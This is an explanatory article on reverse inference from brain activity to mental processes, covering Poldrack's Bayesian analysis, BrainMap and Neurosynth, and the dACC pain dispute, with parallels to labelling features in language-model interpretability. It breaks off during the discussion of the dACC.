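# Reverse Inference from Activity to Function in Brain Imaging and Neural Network Interpretability

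## What reverse inference is and what it works on

Reverse inference is reasoning from activity in one part of a brain or an artificial neural network to the mental process or content behind that activity. Suppose a brain region that usually responds to rewards becomes active during a new task. A neuroscientist who concludes that people find the task rewarding has made a reverse inference. AI researchers do much the same when they find a unit in a language model that becomes active on text about some topic, and later take its activity as a sign that the model is processing that topic. Forward inference goes in the opposite direction, from a task or process to the activity it produces.

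Much of the debate in neuroscience goes back to a short article by the psychologist Russell Poldrack, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Its argument is easier to follow if you know roughly what researchers in the two fields measure.

### What a brain scan measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the firing of neurons indirectly, by tracking the oxygen in the blood around them. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) describes how the signal arises. Active neurons use more energy, oxygen-rich blood flows towards them, and the local rise in oxygenated relative to deoxygenated blood strengthens the magnetic signal. The signal peaks five or six seconds after the stimulus and takes about twelve seconds to return to its starting level.

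The scanner divides the brain into voxels, small blocks usually a few millimetres across. Researchers compare each voxel's signal during a target task with its signal during a control task or rest, and the difference is called a contrast. They can test every voxel separately and map the ones that pass a statistical threshold. They can instead study a chosen set of voxels, called a region of interest. *Subliminal Emotional Faces Elicit Predominantly Right-Lateralized Amygdala Activation* explains that researchers then average the signal over the whole region and run one test.

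Calling a region "active", then, means that its signal was reliably higher in one condition than in another. The same region may be active compared with rest and inactive compared with a more demanding control task. A blank area on the map does not prove that nothing happened there. Richard Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, points out that a voxel can respond to a task and still miss the statistical threshold.

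Researchers disagree about how closely the fMRI signal follows neural activity. The Technical University of Munich's *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025) announced that in around 40 percent of cases, a stronger signal accompanied reduced brain activity, inferred from oxygen consumption. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of the mismatch to noise. For 77.2 percent of the voxels, the estimates of oxygen use were too uncertain to show whether the two measures agreed. Where the fMRI signal rose and the oxygen estimate was reliable, the two measures almost always agreed.

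### The parts of a neural network

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network then updates these numbers, which are called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the different parts of such a network do.

The smallest part is a neuron, which combines its inputs into a single number. An attention head is a larger component that moves information from one token to another. Some heads follow recognisable grammatical patterns. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) cites 2019 work on BERT, an early language model, in which some heads connected verbs with their direct objects and others connected nouns with their determiners, with over 75 percent accuracy.

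Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so researchers also look for patterns spread over many neurons. Such a pattern, called a feature, is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) illustrates the idea with a well-known result from an older language model. Subtracting the list of numbers for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

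Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of the network being studied. Its encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, and training pushes most of these to zero. Its decoder stores a direction for each number, scales the directions by their numbers, and adds them up to approximate the original activations. This describes the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

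The rebuilt activations are only approximate. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Ablation and activation patching are common experiments throughout the field. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's activity to see what changes. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, often a corrupted copy of the first, and measures how much the model's output changes.

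Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over brain imagers because they can read every activation exactly, without delay, and rerun the same input as often as they like. However, they still have to infer what an activation means.

### The three-step argument

Poldrack found the same pattern of reasoning in the discussion sections of many fMRI papers, his own included. In slightly simplified form it runs:

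1. In this study, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
3. Therefore task A engages process X.

The conclusion does not follow. The earlier studies support the claim that if process X is engaged, area Z is active. Inferring from the new study that X is engaged because Z is active reverses that conditional, a fallacy called affirming the consequent. It is like concluding that it is raining because the sky is cloudy. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only when people used process X, but few brain regions are likely to be that specialised. Poldrack still regards the inference as a source of evidence, whose strength depends on how selectively the region responds and how likely the process was to be engaged in the first place.

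In many papers, reverse inference is an afterthought. Researchers find activity in a region they didn't expect, then look for earlier studies that might explain it. In other papers, the main conclusion depends on reverse inference. Poldrack gives two examples, both involving the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards such as money.

De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues, in *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), asked why people pay to punish cheats even when they gain nothing. Volunteers played a game in pairs for real money. Player A could give 10 money units to player B, and the experimenters quadrupled the gift. B could then return half of the resulting total or keep everything. If B kept everything, A had a minute to decide on a punishment. During that minute, the researchers scanned A with positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow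 using a radioactive tracer. In one condition A could take money from B at no cost to A, and in another the punishment was only symbolic. The dorsal striatum was more active when the punishment took money from B, and the researchers inferred that people get satisfaction from punishing cheats.

This inference had support beyond the three steps. The team had predicted activity in reward areas before the scans. Also, among the 11 people who imposed the maximum punishment when punishing was free, those with more activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum, spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it. Anticipated satisfaction would explain that correlation, but so might a stronger drive to act, with no pleasure in it.

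Poldrack's other example is *Pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine* (Ferris, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2005), which used fMRI to compare the brains of mother rats nursing their pups with those of mother rats given cocaine. The striatum was more active during nursing, and the paper's title states the team's conclusion. A Society for Neuroscience press release, *Maternal Nursing Instinct Found to Be More Biologically Rewarding Than Ingesting Cocaine* (2004), made a stronger claim. It opens by saying that female rats, given the choice, prefer nursing to cocaine, but the only method it describes is brain imaging.

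The best-known public dispute over reverse inference concerned *You Love Your iPhone. Literally*, an opinion article in The New York Times by the branding consultant Martin Lindstrom (2011). It described an fMRI experiment on 16 people aged 18 to 25 who heard or watched a ringing iPhone. Their insular cortex became active. Lindstrom called this region "associated with feelings of love and compassion" and concluded that the subjects loved their phones. He also concluded that people who only heard the phone had "seen" it too, because their visual cortex was active.

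Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011) that the insular cortex is active in as many as a third of all brain imaging studies and that, in research on decisions, it is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones. Poldrack's later slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, give a lower figure of up to 20 percent of studies for some voxels. On either figure, Lindstrom's result is compatible with many mental states besides love, such as disgust or irritation at a ringing phone.

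### Henson's forward inference

Henson's article appeared in the same journal issue as Poldrack's and proposed another way to learn about the mind from scans. Henson uses "forward inference" narrowly, to mean using different patterns of brain activity to choose between cognitive theories. Suppose two tasks differ in some mental process according to one theory, but draw on the same processes according to a rival theory. If the tasks produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, the evidence favours the first theory.

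Henson's example is recognition memory. People sometimes remember the moment they saw a word, and sometimes only know that they have seen it. In single-process theories, these are stronger and weaker degrees of one kind of memory, while in dual-process theories they are two kinds. An fMRI study by Henson and colleagues appeared to favour dual-process theories, because an area in the posterior cingulate cortex was more active for "remember" judgments and an area in the right frontal cortex was more active for "know" judgments.

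Two brain maps that look different don't justify such a conclusion, since noise alone can push one region over the threshold and leave another below it. Henson asks for a statistical interaction, meaning that the difference between the conditions differs between the regions. Both regions must also change in the same direction from a baseline in at least one condition. Without that check, a single process that excites one region and inhibits the other could be mistaken for two.

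Forward inference assumes only that, within one experiment, the same process does not use different regions in different conditions, so nobody needs to know what either region does. However, it can only compare the theories being considered. Henson's group suspected that the right frontal activity had more to do with checking a doubtful decision than with memory strength, so they ran a second study in which people rated their confidence. The frontal area was most active for low-confidence answers, whether people judged the word old or new. A theory with one kind of memory plus an extra checking process could now explain the results.

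Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, adds that the method is lopsided, because only a null result can support a theory that predicts no difference, while almost any difference supports its rival. Some of those differences may have mundane causes, such as people answering "yes" more often in one task than in the other.

### Assigning a role and reading a state

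The three-step argument contains two inferences that are easy to confuse. Researchers assign a role when they infer the function of a region or component from the tasks or inputs that activate it. They read a state when they take that role as known and infer from the part's activity what a brain or model is doing now. Lindstrom took a role for the insula from earlier research and read a state from 16 new scans.

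In interpretability, researchers often assign a role to a component by collecting the inputs on which it is most active, looking for what those inputs have in common and writing a label. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this label is a hypothesis until someone has tested it. Reading a state comes later, when the component becomes active on a new input and the researcher relies on the label. Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for the field, including one that involves reading states, which is monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour.

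If researchers assign a brain region the wrong role, they will misread its activity in later studies, however good the measurements are. *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (Poldrack and Wagner, 2004) defends reverse inference with a case that also shows this weakness. Earlier studies had compared tasks about the meaning of words, such as deciding whether a word is abstract or concrete, with tasks about their sound, such as counting syllables. The front part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex responded more during the meaning tasks and the back part more during the sound tasks, so researchers assigned meaning to the front part and sound to the back.

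They then used these roles to address the old question of whether people can form lasting memories of words by repeating them without thinking about what they mean. During rote repetition, activity in the back part predicted which words people would later remember. Since that part supposedly handled sound, Poldrack and Wagner concluded that processing the sound of words helps create memories.

That conclusion depends entirely on labeling the back part as a region for sound. A review of earlier scans had already found it active in some tasks about meaning. If its role is broader than sound, people repeating words may have been thinking about their meaning after all. The link between brain activity and later memory would still hold, but it could not rule this out.

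The label on the front part is also doubtful. A 2002 study by Gold and Buckner found the region active when people judged the vowels in made-up words, which have no meaning, and proposed that it controls processing of any kind. Poldrack and Wagner answer that its activity was more than twice as great when people judged the meaning of real words. This is a good reason to think the region's activity is related to meaning, but it isn't enough to infer from activity there in a new task that people are processing meaning.

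The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* gives an example from neural networks, a feature labelled "coffee" that also activates on coffins. A monitor that flags a conversation as being about coffee whenever this feature is active would wrongly flag a discussion of a funeral. The monitor would have measured a real activation correctly, so fixing the error would require correcting the label rather than improving the measurement.

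A reverse inference can be unreliable even when the region's label is correct. The insular cortex may well play a part in love, but its activity at the sound of a ringtone would still be weak evidence of love, because the region is active in many studies of other things.

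## How much an activation tells about a mental process

Bayes' theorem lets researchers calculate how strongly a piece of evidence, such as the insula's activity, supports a conclusion. Poldrack applies it to the inference from clouds to rain. Suppose that out of 100 days, 30 are cloudy and 20 are rainy, and every rainy day is cloudy. Then it rains on 20 of the 30 cloudy days, so seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.67.

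### The formula

Let X mean that a task engages a certain mental process, and let A mean that a certain brain region is active. P(A | X) is the probability of A given X, and P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. The probability that both are true is P(A | X) × P(X), and it is also P(X | A) × P(A). Setting these equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(X | A) = P(A | X) × P(X) / P(A)

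The region can be active with the process or without it, so P(A) is the sum of two parts:

P(A) = P(A | X) × P(X) + P(A | not X) × P(not X)

P(X) is the prior probability of the process, before anyone looks at the scan, and P(X | A) is the posterior probability, after they look. In forward inference, researchers engage a known process and measure whether the region responds, which gives P(A | X).

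It is easy to forget P(A | not X), the probability of the activation when the process is absent. Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* quotes an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni. Suppose difficult working memory tasks activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 80 percent of the time, and tasks involving pain, emotion recognition and other processes activate it about as often. Activity in the region is then no evidence of which of these tasks a person is doing, so the posterior equals the prior. Someone who overlooked the other tasks might wrongly conclude that a person with activity there has an 80 percent chance of doing a working memory task.

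The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(A | X) / P(A | not X)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. With only two hypotheses, X and not X, it equals the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. In the weather example, 10 of the 80 dry days are cloudy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.125, or 8. Clouds therefore raise the odds of rain from 1:4 to 2:1.

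The prior depends on the task. Language is far more likely to be involved when people name pictures than when they press a button at a flash of light. Poldrack points out that P(X) should therefore be P(X | T), where T is the task, and drops the T only to keep the formula short. Putting it back gives:

P(X | A, T) = P(A | X) × P(X | T) / [P(A | X) × P(X | T) + P(A | not X) × P(not X | T)]

The two activation rates are still not conditioned on the task, T. This assumes that a region's chance of being active depends only on whether the task engages X. That is hard to believe for tasks that don't engage X, since they have little in common. Calzavarini and Cevolani mention proposals to condition every term on the task. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepts the mathematics but replies that researchers rarely have earlier data from a similar task when they make a reverse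 inference.

### Broca's area in the BrainMap database

To put numbers into the formula, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He tested the inference from activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, to language. He centred a 20 mm-wide cube on a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed either the sound or the meaning of words, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside the cube.

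| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (a rate of 0.191) and in 199 of 2,353 other comparisons (0.085). Dividing the rates gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

With a prior of 0.5, meaning that language was as likely as not before the scan, the posterior is 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), or 0.69. The odds that the task engages language are now 2.3 to 1, so someone who concludes that it does will still be wrong about three times in ten.

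A prior of 0.5 is too high for a comparison picked at random from the database, because only 27 percent of the comparisons involve language. A prior of 0.27 gives a posterior of 0.45. This matches the counts in the table, where 166 of the 365 comparisons with activity in the cube in Broca's area, fewer than half, were language comparisons. That fraction is the precision of the activation as a sign of language.

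Many reverse inferences start from an even lower prior. Poldrack notes that researchers generally use them to detect a process that the task does not directly manipulate. With a prior of 0.1, the activation doubles the probability that the task engages language, but the posterior is still only 0.20, so concluding that it does would be wrong four times in five.

Cevolani and Coraci (2020), in *Reverse inference, Bayesian confirmation, and the neuroscience of moral reasoning*, distinguish between confirming a process and making it probable. Evidence confirms a process if it makes the process any more likely than before. With a prior of 0.1, activity in Broca's area confirms language processing but leaves it improbable. A process that was almost certain before the scan can also remain so without the scan confirming it. Coraci and Cevolani (2022), in *L'analisi bayesiana dell'inferenza inversa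 in neuroscienza*, object to the widespread use of flat priors, such as 0.5 for each of two hypotheses, because they blur this distinction. With a prior of 0.5, any likelihood ratio above 1 makes the process more likely than not, so every process the scan confirms also looks probable.

Poldrack judges the Bayes factor of 2.3 on a scale attributed to the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. He compares this convention to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The scale applies to the change in the odds, so even strong evidence can leave the conclusion uncertain. For example, a Bayes factor of 10 raises a prior probability of 0.1 only to 0.53.

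Inactivity in a region is even less informative than activity. The cube was inactive in 81 percent of the language comparisons and 92 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.88. Finding no activity there lowers a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47, because the region's sensitivity to language, as BrainMap records it, is very low.

These figures are rough. If all the comparisons were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio would be about 1.9 to 2.7, and any ratio in that range is weak evidence. The true uncertainty is greater, because the papers contributed more than four comparisons each on average, and comparisons from one paper often share participants and methods. Poldrack presented the analysis as a proof of concept, and researchers have since repeated it with much larger databases. "Language" is also a coarse category, so we can learn little from the result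 about a specific process such as parsing a sentence.

### Smaller regions

Poldrack repeated the search with cubes of other sizes centred on the same point. The posteriors below follow from his Bayes factors.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
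| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Only the smallest cube provides moderate evidence on Jeffreys' scale. Poldrack concludes that researchers can make stronger reverse inferences from smaller regions, but warns that the regions they usually name are large. Researchers often equate Broca's area with the pars triangularis, a part of the left frontal lobe. In a standard brain atlas, its volume is about 20,000 cubic millimetres, roughly that of a cube 28 mm wide. Going by the table, activity somewhere in a region of that size would have a Bayes factor of around 2.

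The advantage of the 4 mm cube may be smaller than it looks. It has 1/125 of the volume of the 20 mm cube, so many fewer comparisons will have reported activity inside it, and a ratio of small counts is unreliable. Poldrack also centred every cube on a point already known to respond to language, so a small cube placed elsewhere in Broca's area might do worse.

### Two meanings of selectivity

Poldrack describes selectivity as the ratio of process-specific activation to the likelihood of activation across all tasks, P(A | X) / P(A). He then calculates a Bayes factor, P(A | X) / P(A | not X). People call both ratios "selectivity", but their values differ. For the 20 mm cube, P(A) is 365/3,222, or 0.113, so the first ratio is 1.7, while the Bayes factor is 2.3.

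The ratio to the overall rate depends on how many studies of X the database contains, because those studies are part of the overall rate. If the activation rates stay at 0.191 for language comparisons and 0.085 for other comparisons, this ratio is 2.0 when language comparisons make up 10 percent of the database, 1.4 when they make up 50 percent, and 1.06 when they make up 90 percent. By this measure, a region would seem less selective for language simply because more people had published studies of language, but the likelihood ratio is 2.3 in all three cases.

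Researchers still compare how often a brain region activates during a task with how often it activates overall. *Multi-Modal Imaging of Neural Correlates of Motor Speed Performance* used BrainMap to work out the functions of several regions, and tested whether P(Activation | Task) was significantly higher than P(Activation). The paper acknowledges that the results depend on the number and frequency of tasks in the database.

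Confusing the two ratios can produce wrong probabilities, including some above 1. The first version of Bayes' theorem above multiplies the prior by P(A | X) / P(A), which is correct only if P(A) was calculated with the same prior. Multiplying the 1.7 from BrainMap by a prior of 0.5 gives 0.84 instead of 0.69, and multiplying it by a prior of 0.7 gives 1.18.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, but it depends on which tasks are included in "not X". This category covers every other kind of task in the database, and some of these activate the region more than others. Poldrack found activity in the cube in 199 of the 2,353 comparisons that did not involve language. Suppose, with an invented split, that 1,000 of these comparisons were on music and working memory, 150 of them with activity, and 1,353 were on vision and movement, 49 of them with activity. The likelihood ratio for language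 against music or working memory is then only 0.191/0.150, or 1.3, while against vision or movement it is 5.3. Starting from even odds, the same activation gives language a posterior probability of 0.56 against the first group and 0.84 against the second.

The likelihood ratio of 2.3 is therefore an average over whatever else people had studied. Doubling the number of music and memory comparisons in this example would lower it to 1.8 without changing how the region responds to any task. For a particular study, the useful likelihood ratio compares X with the processes the task might plausibly engage instead.

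### Other causes of the same measurement

Poldrack draws the inference as a graph with three levels, with tasks at the top, mental processes in the middle, and measurements such as fMRI activity and behaviour at the bottom. Arrows run from each task to the processes it might engage, and from each process to the measurements it might affect. Each arrow has a probability. Researchers choose the task and observe the measurements, but have to infer the processes.

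Reverse inference goes from an activation back to a mental process X that could have produced it. It works well if X is linked to the activation much more strongly than all the other processes that lead to it. What "not X" includes depends on the task, because a task also engages other processes, and some of these may activate the region too.

Researchers have interpreted activity in the insula in many ways. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (Cao and Reimann, 2020) lists interpretations from consumer studies, including predicted loss, reward, empathic concern and the sensory characteristics of food. A study of people's favourite brands interpreted insula activity as a sign of "urging, addiction, loss aversion, and interpersonal love".

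Behaviour is on the bottom level of the graph alongside brain activity, and Poldrack notes that inferences from behaviour have the same weakness. For example, psychologists often assume that intuitive decisions are fast and deliberate ones slow, and some infer that a decision was intuitive because it was fast. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, point out that people also decide faster when they strongly prefer one option.

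In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with someone else. Selfish choices typically took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, which might suggest that selfishness is the intuitive response. But in many trials, being generous cost a lot and helped the other person little, and people chose the selfish option 64 percent of the time. When the options differed equally in value to the person choosing, selfish and generous decisions took equally long.

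An earlier study had found that people who decided faster gave more money to a shared pot, and had suggested that cooperation is intuitive. Krajbich and colleagues then ran the same game at three levels of personal cost. By changing the cost, they could reproduce, eliminate or reverse the link between speed and generosity. Like the tasks in a database, the choices offered in an experiment affect how often a measurement occurs without the process researchers want to infer from it.

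### Two ways to strengthen an inference

According to Poldrack, researchers can make a reverse inference more convincing by finding a more selective response or by raising the prior. They can't change how selective a region is, but they can estimate it and choose smaller regions. They can also look at several regions together, if a process engages a distinctive network. If two regions each have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for language, and their activity is independent once we know whether the task engages language, the combined ratio is about 5. It stays close to 2.3 if the two regions are nearly always active together.

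Researchers can raise the prior by choosing a task that is very likely to engage the process. This makes the conclusion safer but less dependent on the scan. With a prior of 0.9, activity in Broca's area raises the probability that language processing is engaged only to 0.95, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the choice of task. Because the task must be chosen in advance, this strategy does little for a researcher who finds unexpected activity and looks for an explanation afterwards.

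Behavioural evidence can also raise the prior. Poldrack's example is a study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues (2001), *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. Most people say it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most also say it is wrong to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this would also kill one person to save five. The team suspected that the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response.

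"An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment" (Greene et al., 2001) reports two experiments, each with nine people who were scanned while they responded to 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley. Others were "impersonal", such as diverting the trolley, or had nothing to do with morality, such as choosing between a bus and a train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other two kinds in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus. Earlier studies had associated all three regions with emotion, so the researchers inferred that personal dilemmas engage emotion more.

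They had also predicted that people who approve of pushing the stranger would respond more slowly, because they would have to overcome an emotional reaction. In the second experiment, people took longer to call the action in a personal dilemma "appropriate" than to call it "inappropriate", and impersonal dilemmas showed no such delay. Poldrack counts this as converging evidence that strengthens the reverse inference, to the degree that the team's explanation of the delay is plausible.

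Invented numbers illustrate how much the delay could help. Suppose the prior probability that personal dilemmas engage emotion more is 0.5, and the delay is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. The delay alone raises the probability to 0.75. An activation with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 then raises it to 0.87, provided the two pieces of evidence are independent given the process. The activation alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.69.

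In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the response times and found that the delay in approving harm in personal dilemmas was an artefact. Several of these dilemmas proposed a harmful act with no good reason for it, and people rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for "inappropriate" answers. In dilemmas with a real conflict, such as the footbridge case, approving took no longer than disapproving. Greene (2009) accepts their finding in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*.

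Greene argues that the theory still holds because later studies support it without relying on those response times. In one, people judged dilemmas with a real conflict while doing a distracting task. The distraction slowed their decisions to sacrifice one person to save several, but not their refusals, which suggests that decisions to sacrifice depend more on deliberate thought. In another, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have impaired emotional responses, approved of such sacrifices about five times as often as healthy people did.

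The patient study is a good reason to set a higher prior for emotion in dilemmas like the footbridge case, but it does not make the 2001 scans stronger evidence. The earlier studies that Greene and colleagues cited show that the three regions are active when people feel emotions, which helps to establish P(A | X). To judge how much the scans add, we would also need to know how often the same regions are active when people reason about other people's actions without much emotion.

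## Estimating selectivity from databases of brain studies

Poldrack's calculation from BrainMap covered one region and one broad process, and experts had entered the database's results by hand. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues, 2011) describes Neurosynth, a program that automatically extracts results from published papers and estimates how selectively each point in the brain responds to hundreds of processes.

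### From papers to brain maps

Neurosynth works in four steps:

1. It counts the words in each paper. In the 2011 version, a paper counted as a study of pain if "pain" made up at least one in every 1,000 words of the full text. Later versions use only the abstract.
2. It searches the paper's tables for coordinates, sets of three numbers that give the location of activity in a standard brain.
3. It marks each voxel within 10 mm of a reported coordinate as active in that paper, and all other voxels as inactive.
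4. For each voxel and each term, it counts the papers that have both the activity and the term, only one of them, or neither.

The first database held 100,953 coordinates from 3,489 papers in 17 journals. In a test, the program found 84 percent of the coordinates that people had entered by hand, and about 3 percent of the coordinates it extracted were false.

The four counts form the same kind of table that Poldrack made for Broca's area. They give P(activation | term), the share of papers with the term that report activity at the voxel. A forward inference map shows these values, and a reverse inference map shows P(term | activation), calculated with Bayes' theorem. Both maps omit voxels where a statistical test finds no reliable link between the term and the activity.

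Small counts can produce extreme estimates, so the program adds two imaginary papers to each group, one with activity at the voxel and one without. If none of the 20 papers that use a rare term report activity there, the estimated rate is 1/22 instead of zero.

Neurosynth counts each paper once, so it doesn't treat several comparisons from one paper as independent evidence. But it pools everything in the paper's tables, so if a paper on pain also reports a memory task, activity from the memory task counts as evidence about pain. It also can't distinguish increases in activity from decreases, although Yarkoni and colleagues found that decreases made up a small share of published results and had little effect on the maps.

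### A prior of 0.5 for every term

Neurosynth sets the prior probability of every term to 0.5, as if half of all papers used it. If a is P(activation | term) and b is P(activation | no term), the priors cancel:

P(term | activation) = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b) = a / (a + b)

Yarkoni and colleagues chose this prior because some terms are far more common than others. If they had used the true frequencies as priors, common terms would have high posteriors almost everywhere and rare terms would have low ones, which would make the maps hard to compare.

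The result is a likelihood ratio on a different scale. A posterior of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 1, and a posterior of 0.8 to a ratio of 4. It is therefore a reasonable measure of selectivity, but it is easy to misread as the probability that a paper reporting the activity is about the term. The Neurosynth website includes a warning that the figure assumes a uniform prior.

Neurosynth now covers 14,371 studies, and its map for pain draws on 516 of them, or 3.6 percent. At that base rate, if a voxel has a posterior of 0.8 for pain calculated with a prior of 0.5, only about 13 percent of the papers that report activity there use the term "pain".

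As with BrainMap, the 3.6 percent is the right prior only for a paper picked at random from the database. The prior for a new scan should be based on that scan's task.

### Regions that are active in many studies

Yarkoni and colleagues compared forward and reverse maps for working memory, emotion and pain. In studies of working memory, the most consistently active regions were the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior insula and dorsal medial frontal cortex. The reverse map instead showed the anterior prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex. For emotion, the most selective regions were the amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex. For pain, the strongest results in the insula were at the front in the forward map and at the back in the reverse map.

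Several frontal regions were active in many studies of pain and emotion, yet activity there made both terms less likely. This can happen when a region is active more often in other studies. Suppose a region is active in 15 percent of pain studies and 20 percent of the rest. If the probability of pain starts at 0.5, activity in that region lowers it to 0.43.

A high overall rate of activity in a region also limits how strong any inference from it can be, and Chang (2012) names this as an obstacle to working out what the insula does. If an insula voxel is active in 20 percent of studies, the highest rate in the Poldrack Lab slides, then b is close to 20 percent there for most terms, because few papers use any one term. Even if every pain study reported activity there, the likelihood ratio would be only about 5, and only about 16 percent of the papers reporting activity there would be about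 pain. If 40 percent of pain studies did, the ratio would be 2, lower than Poldrack's figure for language in Broca's area.

Patterns across the whole brain can be more informative. Yarkoni and colleagues built a classifier that combines the evidence from all voxels as if they were independent. They tested it on 281 brain maps from individual people who had done a working memory task, looked at unpleasant pictures or felt painful heat. Choosing among these three, the classifier correctly identified 94 percent of the working memory maps, 70 percent of the emotion maps and 65 percent of the pain maps, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

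The classifier labelled only 2 percent of the other maps as pain, so a "pain" label had a likelihood ratio of roughly 30. That figure applies only if working memory and emotion are the only alternatives. When the team tested 25 terms in pairs on published studies, the average accuracy was 72 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the classifier could not distinguish "executive" from "working memory" at all.

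### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Researchers have linked it to pain, executive control, conflict between possible responses, and salience (how much a stimulus stands out). Yarkoni and colleagues used it in 2011 as an example of a region whose activity may not be diagnostic of any one process.

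Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used a later version of Neurosynth with 10,903 studies and reached a very different conclusion. They first noted that the 2011 paper had used the wrong coordinates for the dACC. Those coordinates were in the supplementary motor area or just in front of it, directly above the cingulate.

They then made maps for 21 terms related to pain, executive control, conflict and salience. In the forward maps, every term was linked to at least some activity in the dACC. In the reverse maps, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were linked to activity in most of the region. For four of the terms, they also tested eight evenly spaced points along the middle of the dACC.

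| Term | Studies | Points with a significant link | Highest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 410 | 7 of 8 | 11.98 in the dACC |
| Executive | 531 | 0 of 8 | 6.67 anywhere in the brain |
| Conflict | 246 | 1 of 8 | 5.46 anywhere in the brain |
| Salience | 222 | 0 of 8 | 6.09 anywhere in the brain |

A z-score measures how incompatible a result is with there being no link at all. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points. Lieberman and Eisenberger concluded that pain is the best interpretation of activity in the dACC. More speculatively, they proposed that the region responds to threats to survival in general, including hunger, thirst and social rejection.

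Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, responded in a blog post, and he, Poldrack and other researchers later published a letter. Their objections concern different parts of the argument and vary in strength.

**Anatomy.** *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (Yarkoni, 2015) accepts that the 2011 coordinates were wrong. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also claimed that researchers in general mislabel the dACC, because the forward map for the word "dACC" peaks in the supplementary motor area. Yarkoni replies that forward maps favour regions that are active in many kinds of study, and that the reverse map for the same word falls inside the dACC. This answers the claim of widespread mislabeling but doesn't affect the result for pain. Yarkoni agrees that the back of the dACC is more active in pain studies than in many others.

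In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues argue that a link between a dACC voxel and pain can't show that the tissue is specialised for pain, because the voxel averages over neurons with different functions. The dACC contains about 550 million neurons, and recordings from individual neurons show that only a small minority are related to pain. Others respond during attention, movement or the expectation of reward.

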